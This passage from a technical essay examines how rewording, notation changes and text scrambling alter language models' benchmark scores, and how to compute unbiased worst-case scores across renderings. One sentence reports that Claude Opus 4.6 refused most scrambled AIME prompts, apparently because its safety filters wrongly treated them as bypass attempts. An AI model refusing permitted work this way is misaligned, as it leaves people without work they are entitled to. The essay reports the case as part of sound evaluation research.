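Some of the changes may be marking errors. If the annotators' final verdicts were wrong for 1% of answers, independently, then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of the questions on which a model was perfectly consistent would appear to change. The changes on NarrativeQA are the most doubtful, because the annotators agreed least there (a kappa of 0.69). On GPQA Diamond, their kappa was 0.91 and results changed on nearly half the questions, which marking errors are unlikely to explain.

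Hua and colleagues changed the templates but not the problems, so their study also provides little evidence about the effect of rewording. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions, GPT-5 scored about five points lower.

### Whether judging models are sensitive to wording

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reported that rewording a judging model's instructions can also change its verdicts. Hua and colleagues checked their judge in two ways, but neither involved rewording its instructions. In one check, they repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with GPT-4o-mini, and the two judges' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.020 when it judged its own answers. In the other check, the main judge agreed well with human annotators,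 with a kappa of 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did reword them. They introduced typing errors, line breaks or synonyms into the instructions of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the quality of summaries, conversations and images. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Here the text or image takes the place of the student, and each wording of the instructions takes the place of an exam question. The probability that item j receives a rating of at least k under wording p is

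$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the item's underlying quality, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the ratings track quality under that wording, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes as likely as not.

For each wording, Choi and colleagues measured how much the estimated quality varied among items with the same rating. They divided the standard deviation of that figure across wordings by its mean, and treated a result below 0.10 as consistent. No judge was acceptable on every criterion. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini 0.60. More detailed instructions generally helped. Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. On the naturalness of conversations, it improved GPT-4o's result from 0.10 to 0.01 but worsened GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47.

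These results don't contradict Hua and colleagues. Rating fluency on a scale leaves far more room for interpretation than deciding whether "fifty years" matches "50 years". The measure also describes how consistently a judge uses its scale, not how many verdicts would change.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, counted how often 25 judges gave the same verdict on an item under two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They used 880 items and also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge's verdict can change even at temperature 0. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gave the same rating again for only 67% of summaries. Subtracting agreement on the repeated prompt from agreement across wordings gives the change in agreement caused by rewording alone.

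Judges lost an average of 5.7 percentage points when giving yes-or-no verdicts on facts. They lost an average of 18.1 points when rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, but 7.4 once the researchers reduced those ratings to high or low. Much of the instability therefore came from having five ratings to choose from. Losses also varied considerably between judges. On facts, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points and Llama 3 8B lost 11.4.

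Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have anyone independently confirm that their pairs of instructions were equivalent. That check matters because an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, had a template that reversed the meaning of the answers, so consistent judges appeared to contradict themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, compared two wordings on ten questions about which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini's majority preference changed on two of them and GPT-4.1-mini's on three.

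The yes-or-no task is the closest to the one Hua and colleagues gave their judge, but it is harder because the judges had no reference answer and had to supply the facts themselves. A judge with a reference should be more stable. None of these studies measured how much more stable, which would require marking the same outputs under several wordings of the matching instructions. Until someone does this, an evaluator who uses a judging model can't assume that every change from right to wrong comes from the model under test.

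## Why models answer reworded questions differently

Faulty rewordings and marking errors explain some of the changes in score, but probably not all. Researchers have proposed several other causes. A model may have learned the published wording in training, or it may fail to notice that two phrases refer to the same thing. A new notation may require more work, and the model may have to decode an unusual presentation before it can start on the problem.

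### Familiarity with the published wording

Popular benchmarks have been online for years, so a model's training data may well contain their questions and answers. A model that has partly memorised them should do worse when the wording changes, even if the new wording is just as clear.

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called C-BOD. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku and a DeepSeek model each reword the 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested 27 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on both sets of rewordings, and five OpenAI models on Claude's only.

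For each model, let b be the number of questions that it answered correctly only in the original wording, and c the number that it answered correctly only in the new wording. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the questions that the model got right or wrong both times and computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two wordings were equally hard, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Since b + c can't exceed the test's 14,079 questions, any net loss of 233 or more passes that threshold, however many answers changed. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 88.4%, a net loss of 310 questions, so its drop is statistically significant.

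Of the 27 open models, 22 did significantly worse on Claude's rewordings and 20 did on DeepSeek's. The average model lost 2.15% of its original score on Claude's rewordings. The paper's abstract gives 2.75%, but that figure covers only the models with a significant drop. Some rows of the results table look like copying errors, since Gemma 12B and GLM-9B have identical entries for DeepSeek's rewordings, so the figures for individual open models need some caution.

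Cohen-Inger and colleagues treat a significant drop in score as evidence that a model has overfitted to the benchmark. But McNemar's test can only show that the new wording lowered the score. A rewording that is wrong, or slightly harder to read, would also lower the score of a model that had never seen MMLU.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to compare every rewording with its original. It found problems in 1–2% of them, which the researchers corrected, and people reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU set. Yet some of the examples they printed are doubtful. In one question, 7 divided by the reciprocal of an integer y equals 4. The rewording drops the word "reciprocal", which changes 7y = 4 into 7/y = 4. (Neither equation has a whole-number solution, so the original also seems to be misprinted.) The paper attributes the model's error to the loss of a memorised cue. Another rewording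 changed a question about a defendant's most likely verdict into one about "the most probable outcome", which could also be a plea bargain.

Larger and more accurate models tended to lose more, and Cohen-Inger and colleagues take this as a sign that they rely more on the published phrasing. But better models also have more to lose. Suppose rewording spoils a share f of the questions, so that a model can only guess among the four options on those. A model whose original accuracy is a then loses this fraction of its score:

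$$\frac{f(a-0.25)}{a} = f\left(1-\frac{0.25}{a}\right)$$

If f is 3%, a model that started at 30% loses 0.5% of its score and one that started at 90% loses 2.2%. The better model loses more even though neither has memorised anything. The five OpenAI models all lost between 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points, although their original scores ranged from 70% to 91%. They could have lost similar amounts because the new questions were slightly harder, or just as easily because all five had memorised to a similar extent.

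The paper's results on a second benchmark, GPQA, also count against memorisation as the main cause. GPQA is newer than MMLU, and Cohen-Inger and colleagues think that overfitting doesn't yet affect it much. If memorisation were the main cause, rewording should therefore lower scores less on GPQA than on MMLU. But four of the six models they tested on GPQA lost between 9% and 15% of their scores on the mildest rewordings. Gemma 7B lost 10.6%, compared with 1.6% on MMLU. The comparison is rough, because a different model wrote the GPQA rewordings and the benchmark has only 546 questions. Still, something other than familiarity with the published text must have caused at least part of those losses.

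A cleaner test would have the same model reword both the published MMLU questions and new, unpublished questions in the same style. Scores should fall more on the published questions if memorisation is the cause, and about equally on both sets if the rewordings are just harder.

### Translation into a working form

To solve a problem, a model often has to restate it in a form it can work with, as when it turns the bus story into x/20 + x/4 = 6. Rewording can disrupt this step. The disruption is hard to see when a model reasons in ordinary language, but it is easier to see in systems where a language model translates the problem into formal logic and a separate program, the solver, draws the conclusion.

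Suppose a problem says that every student at a school plays a sport and that Mia is a student there. The model can translate this as

$$\forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \text{PlaysSport}(x)), \quad \text{Student}(\text{Mia})$$

and the solver concludes that Mia plays a sport. Now suppose the second sentence calls Mia a pupil, and the model translates it as Pupil(Mia). The solver has no way to know that pupils are students, so it can't reach the conclusion. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, found GPT-4 making this kind of error, including with "student" and "the pupil".

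The researchers first made small changes by hand, at most two per problem, and measured how much GPT-4's accuracy fell. It fell by about 27 points on average when they replaced a name or noun with a pronoun or an indirect description, and by about 22 when they used synonyms. Changing a word's part of speech lowered accuracy by 13 points, and rearranging the sentence lowered it by 11. This order fits the proposed cause, because accuracy fell most with the changes that best hid the fact that two phrases meant the same thing.

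Li and colleagues then built a larger test, SoLT, from five sets of logic problems. A program found the expressions repeated within each problem and collected alternatives for them, mostly from a thesaurus-like database and a database of paraphrases. It discarded sentences whose meaning differed too much from the original, and a language model chose the combination with the most varied vocabulary. This is a harder test than ordinary paraphrasing, which might change "student" to "pupil" throughout and leave the sentences easy to connect.

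In the paper's text, accuracy falls from 51% to 24%, but the figures in its results table are higher. Averaged over six combinations of problem set and solver, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 57% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86% to 49%. The accuracy of the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 57% to 31%.

Li and colleagues also measured the inconsistency directly. If V is the set of concepts and |f(v)| is the number of symbols that the model used for concept v, their score is

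$$\text{SDS} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\bigl(|f(v)|-1\bigr)$$

A score of 0 means each concept has one symbol. The example about Mia has three concepts (student, playing a sport and Mia herself), and one of them has two symbols, so the score is 1/3. GPT-4 scored at most 0.06 on the original problems and between 0.30 and 0.59 on the rewritten ones.

The best evidence for this cause is that fixing the inconsistency recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues had the models keep a table of which expressions shared a symbol and update it as they translated. GPT-4's average rose from 57% to 81% on the rewritten problems but only from 88% to 90% on the originals, so the gap shrank from 30 points to about 10. Telling the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, made no significant difference. Keeping the table roughly doubled the output's length, so some of the gain may have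 come from the extra writing.

In a check on 200 questions, people answered at least 94% correctly in both the original and rewritten versions, though the totals in the paper's table don't add up.

The size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. A solver treats "pupil" and "student" as unrelated symbols, but a model that reasons in words can still infer partway through that the pupil is one of the students.

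### Notation that changes the work

Rewriting a problem in another notation can also change the steps needed to solve it. For example, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has an area of ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. A vector version might instead give the corners as A = (1, 2), B = (6, 2) and C = (1, 14), and ask for half the magnitude of AB × AC. The solver must first subtract coordinates to get the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 12), then compute the product 5 × 12 − 0 × 0 = 60 and halve it. The answer is the same, but the extra steps give the solver more chances to make a mistake.

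In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on GeoRepEval, a set of 158 geometry problems based on Indian school textbooks. Each problem comes in a Euclidean version (lengths and angles described in words), a coordinate version and a vector version. Gemini Pro wrote the variants and mathematicians checked them. Each model answered every version once at temperature 0, with some reasoning before the answer.

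The table gives results for seven of them. The last two columns count the problems that a model solved in only one of the Euclidean and vector versions, whether or not it solved the coordinate version.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three correct | Euclidean but not vector | Vector but not Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 67% | 11 | 4 |
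| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40% | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39% | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46% | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 50% | 47% | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45% | 44% | 35% | 27% | 24 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4% | 22 | 10 |

All seven models did worse on vector problems than on Euclidean ones. By McNemar's test, the difference is clear for Claude Haiku (χ² = 15.2) and GPT-5.2 (7.1), but it could be due to chance for GPT-OSS 20B (3.3) and GPT-5.1 (2.3).

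Jawandhia and colleagues offer several conjectures about the effect of notation. Vector problems are longer and contain more symbols, but the effect remained significant for eight of the eleven models after a statistical adjustment for both. The longer calculation may be another reason, since models often wrote the right formula and then got a sign wrong when they expanded it. Models may also have seen fewer vector problems in training.

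To test whether the models could solve the problems in principle, Jawandhia and colleagues had six of them rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 45% to 97% on vector problems and Claude Haiku's from 46% to 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B barely improved. They conclude that the strong models were failing because of the notation. But Claude Haiku's score also rose from 60% to 94% on the Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion, so conversion can't explain the whole gain.

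Marking might explain some of these results. GPT-5.2 got 61 problems wrong in every notation, and on about 56 of them it gave the same answer all three times. Calculation slips would rarely produce this pattern, but it would appear if the answer key was wrong or the checker rejected the way the model wrote its answer. On the converted problems, Claude Haiku got 92% right in all three notations but gave identical answers on only 74%, so the markers must have accepted differently written answers as correct without counting them as identical. If they were also more lenient than in the original test, the gain from conversion is overstated.

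If a notation is hard because it requires long calculations, a model should do better when a computer does the arithmetic. Nath and colleagues tested this on their algebra problems by having the five models write Python programs for a computer to run. The gap between a model's best and worst form of the problem did not consistently shrink, and for Llama 3.3 70B it grew, so arithmetic slips can't be the only cause. Some models may still have set the problem up wrongly, but others failed for non-mathematical reasons. For example, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures came from breaking the rule that the output contain only code.

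A better way to isolate notation is to compare two notations that require nearly the same steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, did this with randomly generated logic problems. Each problem consists of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and in one task the model has to find values that satisfy every condition. The same condition can take four forms:

| Format | Condition |
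|---|---|
| Mathematical | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| DIMACS, a file format for solvers | 1 -2 3 0 |
| Story | Alice is happy if she gets a crunchy choco cookie, a chewy vanilla one or a crunchy peanut one |
| Dual story | Alice is unhappy only if her cookies are chewy choco, crunchy vanilla and chewy peanut |

(The paper's printed dual story has the same cookies as the story. That would be a different condition, unless "crunchy" and "chewy" also swap meanings.)

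The models did best in mathematical notation, followed by DIMACS and then the stories. A drop on the stories is unsurprising, because the model has to extract the logic from them. The drop in DIMACS is more informative, because DIMACS matches the mathematical version symbol for symbol. On the task of finding a solution, two open models trained to reason at length were less accurate in DIMACS than in mathematical notation, DeepSeek-R1 by 9% and QwQ-32B by 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini was fairly steady across the formats, as were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were less accurate overall.

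The problems were randomly generated, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, and the DIMACS format adds little work. Familiarity with the notation is therefore the most plausible cause. Zhao and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often reasoned directly in DIMACS and confused what its numbers meant, while GPT-4.1 sometimes translated the problem into mathematical notation first. Training on SATQuest problems improved a model's scores, but robustness across formats remained limited. The evidence is modest because each model had only one run on 140 pairs of logical formulas.

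### The cost of decoding an unusual presentation

Some researchers go much further and scramble the text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. One of them writes every second line backwards. Applied to the bus problem, it would begin like this:

```
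A woman rides a bus out of
ruoh rep selim 02 ta nwot
```

Other transformations reverse the order of the words, run the text up and down in columns, or alternate the letters of two different problems. Milder ones insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replace words with labels that the prompt defines. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to decode the problem before solving it, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

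All eight models were built to reason at length, but their results varied widely. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost as much as 54%; Qwen3-30B, for example, lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process most of the scrambled prompts, so its low score is weak evidence that it couldn't decode them. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the prompts as attempts to bypass its rules.

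The pattern of failures suggests that the open models' main difficulty was decoding the text. They did fairly well when a transformation kept words intact and worst when it broke words into letters. A reversed or scattered word reaches the model as a string of short, unfamiliar tokens instead of one or two familiar ones. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when every second line ran backwards and 65% when the text of the same problems ran up and down in columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

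Decoding errors alone could lower a model's score on scrambled problems, even if its mathematical ability stayed the same. If a model decodes a problem correctly with probability d, solves a correctly decoded problem with probability s, and always fails when the decoding is wrong, its accuracy is d × s. A model that solves 90% of the ordinary problems but decodes only 60% of the scrambled ones would therefore score 54% on the scrambled problems.

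An evaluator could estimate d by comparing the model's decoded text with the original problem, but this would miss two ways that decoding can lower the score. A model that uses thousands of tokens on decoding has fewer left for the mathematics, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. Decoding may also make the model worse at the mathematics that follows. In a separate experiment with ordinary text, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one reply and marked only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew.

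These transformations preserve the answer and all the information in the problem, so they count as renderings in the loose sense. But they are not surface changes like using a synonym or a different separator. Golikov and colleagues call them trivial for a person with pen and paper. That may be true, but a person would still need longer to solve the problem and might copy a letter wrongly, and nobody would conclude from that mistake that the person was bad at mathematics.

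The same doubt applies to *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which made the content of questions more roundabout without changing the letters. Its 1,108 questions cover formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions. A family question might replace "Ana is Ben's grandmother" with "Ana is the mother of one of Ben's parents". The second statement is equivalent but adds a step, and a long chain of such descriptions adds many. Performance fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI.

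Borah and colleagues conclude that current models parse questions without deep understanding. To support that, they would need to separate the effect of the roundabout wording from the effect of the extra steps it creates. They could compare each obfuscated question with a plainly worded one that needs as many steps. If a model did equally badly on both, the wording would not be the problem. They could also test people, as Li and colleagues did. People answered nearly all of the SoLT questions correctly in either version, so the models' failures on those questions are much better evidence of a weakness that people don't share.

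### Newer reasoning models

GPT-5.4 lost little on scrambled text, which suggests that decoding is no longer a serious obstacle for some of the best models. Training a model to reason is not enough, though, because the open models that did badly were also reasoning models. Newer models are not always steadier, since GPT-5 lost more than o4-mini on the obfuscated questions.

The evidence on notation is similarly mixed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had smaller gaps than Claude Haiku 4.5 in geometry, but in SATQuest, DeepSeek-R1 was more sensitive to format than DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. Training in reasoning doesn't seem to have fixed the translation problem in Li and colleagues' tests. When the models could revise their own translations, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58% on the rewritten problems, and GPT-4, an older model without such training, averaged 59%.

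The loss from ordinary rewording has changed least between older and newer models. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini lost 2.2 points and the older GPT-4o-mini lost 2.6. Because GPT-5-mini made fewer mistakes to begin with, rewording increased its number of errors by almost a quarter, compared with a tenth for GPT-4o-mini. If some of the rewordings are faulty, better models can't avoid the loss those rewordings cause.

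None of these causes explains why models sometimes succeed on the version that should be harder. Claude Haiku solved four geometry problems in vector form that it failed in Euclidean form, and Llama 3.1 8B solved ten. Nor do these causes explain why different models fail on different kinds of rewording, as Thomas and Thomas found in FormInv. In some cases where a model solved only the harder version, it may have been about equally likely to get the problem right or wrong, so any small change could have altered the result. To find out, an evaluator would have to sample many answers to every version and compare the success rates.

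## How to compute a worst-case score over rewordings

Sampling many answers to each version of each question gives a success rate for every version. For 100 questions with four versions each, that makes 400 success rates, which can be combined into a single score in several ways. Some of these scores show how much wording affects the model, while others fall just as far for a model that wording doesn't affect.

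### Four scores from the same success rates

Let p(i,r) be the chance that a model solves item i in rendering r, and suppose there are N items with K renderings each. The *mean* averages over everything:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{r} p(i,r)$$

The *worst-template score* is the model's average over the items in whichever template gives the lowest average:

$$\text{worst-template} = \min_r \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p(i,r)$$

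The *worst-rendering score* takes the lowest success rate for each item separately, then averages those:

$$\text{worst-rendering} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_r p(i,r)$$

The *all-correct rate* is the share of items that the model should get right in every rendering when it answers each one once. If the runs are independent, their chances multiply:

$$\text{all-correct} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_r p(i,r)$$

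Suppose a model has these chances on two problems, each written as a story and as an equation:

| | Story | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Problem 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly as a story and a 50% chance as an equation, and that its chances on a second question are 60% and 80%. Its mean score is 70%. It averages 75% on the stories and 65% on the equations, so its worst-template score is 65%. Averaging the lower chance for each question, 50% and 60%, gives a worst-rendering score of 55%. The all-correct rate is the average chance of answering both versions of a question correctly. If the answers are independent, this is the average of 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.8, or 46.5%.

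No score in this list can be higher than the one before it. The worst-template score is the lowest of several averages, so it can't exceed their mean. It uses the same template for every item, while the worst-rendering score can use the equation for one problem and the story for the other, so the worst-rendering score can't be higher. The all-correct rate multiplies each item's lowest chance of a correct answer by its chances under the other renderings, none of which is above 1, so it can't be higher either.

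The worst-template score makes sense only if each rendering number refers to the same kind of wording for every item, as when rendering 2 is always "written as an equation". The third paraphrase of one question usually isn't reworded in the same way as the third paraphrase of another, so a worst-template score over paraphrases would depend on their arbitrary numbering.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for scoring a model on its worst result across rewordings. Chatbot users don't write a fixed instruction followed by an input, so there is no template to vary. The researchers instead had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark of everyday requests, and people revised them. For each model, they took the lowest result on each request across the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged those lowest results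 over all requests. Each result was an estimated chance of beating a GPT-4 answer, but the same calculation works with right-or-wrong marks. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all wordings and 9.4% on the worst ones.

### Three models with the same mean

Suppose three models answer 100 items, each in four wordings, and each model has a mean score of 90%. Model A has a 0.9 probability of solving any item in any wording. Model B always solves 90 of the items and never solves the other ten. Model C always solves 60 items and solves each of the other 40 in exactly three of its four wordings. C's failures are spread evenly, so it fails ten items in each wording.

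| Model | Mean | Worst-template | Worst-rendering | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Only C is sensitive to wording, and only the worst-rendering score distinguishes it from both others. The worst-template score does not, because C fails different items in different renderings. If all 40 failures came in the same rendering, the worst-template score would also be 60%.

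The all-correct rate makes A look almost as bad as C. A's 65.6% is 0.9⁴, and A would score the same if all four renderings were identical. With ten renderings, its all-correct rate would be 35%. A low all-correct rate can therefore mean that a model is sensitive to wording or that its answers vary from run to run. Either way, a company whose customers ask the same question in four ways will give at least one of them a wrong answer about as often with A as with C. But rewriting the questions more clearly could help only C.

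### Repeated runs of the same wording

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score for repeated runs that resembles the all-correct rate. Their benchmark tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and the shop's rules and the customer's preferences allow only one final state of the database. The score, *pass^k*, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If p(i) is the chance of success on task i in one trial,

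$$\text{pass\^{}k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p(i)^k$$

This is the all-correct rate with k copies of the same rendering. An older score with a similar name, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds:

$$\text{pass@k} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(1-p(i)\bigr)^k$$

Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For model A, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works, while pass^k is better for tasks such as handling refunds, where a success on one attempt doesn't help a customer whose refund went wrong on another.

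To estimate either score, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least k, and counts the successes c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With nine successes in ten trials, 126 of the 210 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimated chance that all four succeed is 60%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 65.6%, and this shortcut overestimates on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how the same shortcut underestimates pass@k.

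GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Newer work still uses this kind of scoring. *CAST* (2026) reports pass^k for agents that use tools, and in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, only 26 of 699 model-task pairs earned full credit on all five runs.

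In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer. It receives the same instructions each time but phrases its messages differently, so some of the failures reflected in pass^k may come from wording rather than sampling noise.

When the wording is under the evaluator's control, comparing pass^k with the all-correct rate shows whether wording matters. The evaluator computes pass^K for each of the K renderings, averages the results and subtracts the all-correct rate. The difference can't be negative, because the average of several numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean:

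$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_r p(i,r)^K \;\ge\; \prod_r p(i,r)$$

The average pass^K and the all-correct rate are equal only if the model's success rate is the same in every rendering. For A both are 65.6%, and for B both are 90%. For C, the average pass^4 is 90% and the all-correct rate is 60%. An evaluator can estimate both quantities without bias with at least K runs of each rendering.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also measure the two kinds of instability separately, but their robustness measure would miss C's sensitivity to wording. For consistency over repeated runs, they average (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. The average is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. With enough runs, A gets 0.64, while B and C get 1. For robustness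 to paraphrase, they divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts and cap the result at 1. C gets a perfect score because it solves 90 items in every rendering.

### Why the lowest observed success rate is too low

The worst-rendering score picks out C, but it is hard to estimate. An evaluator doesn't know the true success rates and has to use observed ones, some of which will be low by chance. Taking the lowest observed rate for each item tends to select the rates that are low by chance.

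Suppose an evaluator runs model A ten times on each of the four renderings of an item. The number of correct answers for one rendering, X, follows a binomial distribution with an average of 9. The average of the lowest of the four counts is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{10} P(X \ge m)^4 \approx 8.0$$

So A's estimated worst-rendering score is about 80%, although its true score is 90%. B and C don't have this problem, since they give the same result every time for the same rendering. The evaluator would conclude that A is more sensitive to wording than B, when neither is sensitive at all.

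The error depends on the number of runs per rendering:

| Runs per rendering | A's estimated worst-rendering score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

When each of an item's four wordings is run once, the item's lowest score is 1 only if all four answers are right. Averaging these minimums over items therefore gives the all-correct rate, which is the share of items the model answers correctly in every wording. The same is true of any study that runs each wording once and reports a per-item minimum, even if the result goes by another name.

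Adding items doesn't reduce the error, because the error is in the same direction for every item. With 100 items and ten runs per rendering, a 95% confidence interval for A would typically run from about 78% to 82%. With 10,000 items, it would be much narrower but still centred on 80%.

This is a well-known problem in statistics, usually described for the maximum. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest of several sample averages overestimates the highest true average, on average, unless the best option is certain to come out on top. By the same proof, the lowest sample average underestimates the lowest true average. The error can be greatest when all the options are equally good, as when wording doesn't affect a model's scores. The paper also reports earlier proofs that no estimator is unbiased in general, so an evaluator must choose which errors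 to accept.

The size of the error also depends on how often the model succeeds. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measures how stable models' moral verdicts are across paraphrases. It warns that without a correction, a perfectly stable model would look less stable if its verdicts were split evenly than if they nearly all went one way. The same applies to right and wrong answers, so two models that are equally insensitive to wording can have different estimated losses just because one answers fewer items correctly.

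### Ways to reduce the error

The simplest remedy is to run each rendering more often, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes roughly four times as many. With 100 items and four renderings of each, a hundred runs per rendering means 40,000 answers, and A's estimate would still be three points too low.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, because the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it can turn a tiny difference between renderings into a large one. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false item with a single token, and its chances of being right in the four renderings are 0.52, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.49. Wording hardly matters, and the worst success rate is 49%. At temperature zero, the model is always right on the first three renderings and always wrong on the fourth, so the item's worst-case score is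 0.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because the variation between runs can reappear as variation between questions, which further runs can't remove. Where a model answers in one token without a chain of thought, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer. This gives p(i,r) without sampling, so the minimum is exact. The method works only if the probabilities match what the model would write, and Hua and colleagues found that with some templates they don't.

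A better remedy for models that write out their reasoning is to find the worst rendering with one set of runs and score it with another. The evaluator doesn't use the second set to choose the rendering, so the choice doesn't bias the score downward. For model A, every rendering has a true success rate of 90%, so the new runs average 90% whichever rendering the evaluator picked.

This method errs in the opposite direction when the renderings really differ. If the evaluator happens to pick a rendering that isn't the worst, the new runs will give too high a score. Suppose a model solves three renderings of an item 90% of the time and the fourth 60% of the time. The table compares the lowest of four ten-run averages with the average of ten new runs of the rendering that came out lowest, with ties broken at random.

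| Success rates in the four renderings | True worst | Lowest ten-run average | New runs of the apparent worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 60% | 60% | 59% | 64% |

(The figures are averages over many repetitions.)

In the second row, the evaluator picks the right rendering about 88% of the time, so new runs overestimate the score by about four points. The plain minimum is off by only one point, because a rendering that is much worse than the others usually scores lowest anyway. Van Hasselt proves that new runs are not always more accurate than the plain minimum. The two estimates err in opposite directions on average, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true score. If they are close, the choice of method hardly matters.

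The new runs also take little extra compute, a quarter more with four renderings and a tenth more with ten. An evaluator who can't do any new runs can split the existing ones in half, use one half to choose the worst rendering and the other to score it, then swap the halves and average the results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that swapping gives a less variable estimate than using each half in only one role. However, each choice is then based on half as many runs, so it is wrong more often.

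An evaluator can also replace the minimum with a low quantile, such as the second-lowest of ten renderings, so that one faulty rendering can't decide an item's score. This reduces the error from sampling noise but doesn't eliminate it. If an evaluator ran model A ten times on each of ten renderings, the lowest average would be about 74% and the second-lowest about 81%, both well below 90%. A quantile also measures something different from the minimum, since a model that fails one rendering in ten and solves the rest has a minimum of 0 and a second-lowest score of 100%.

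### More renderings give lower scores

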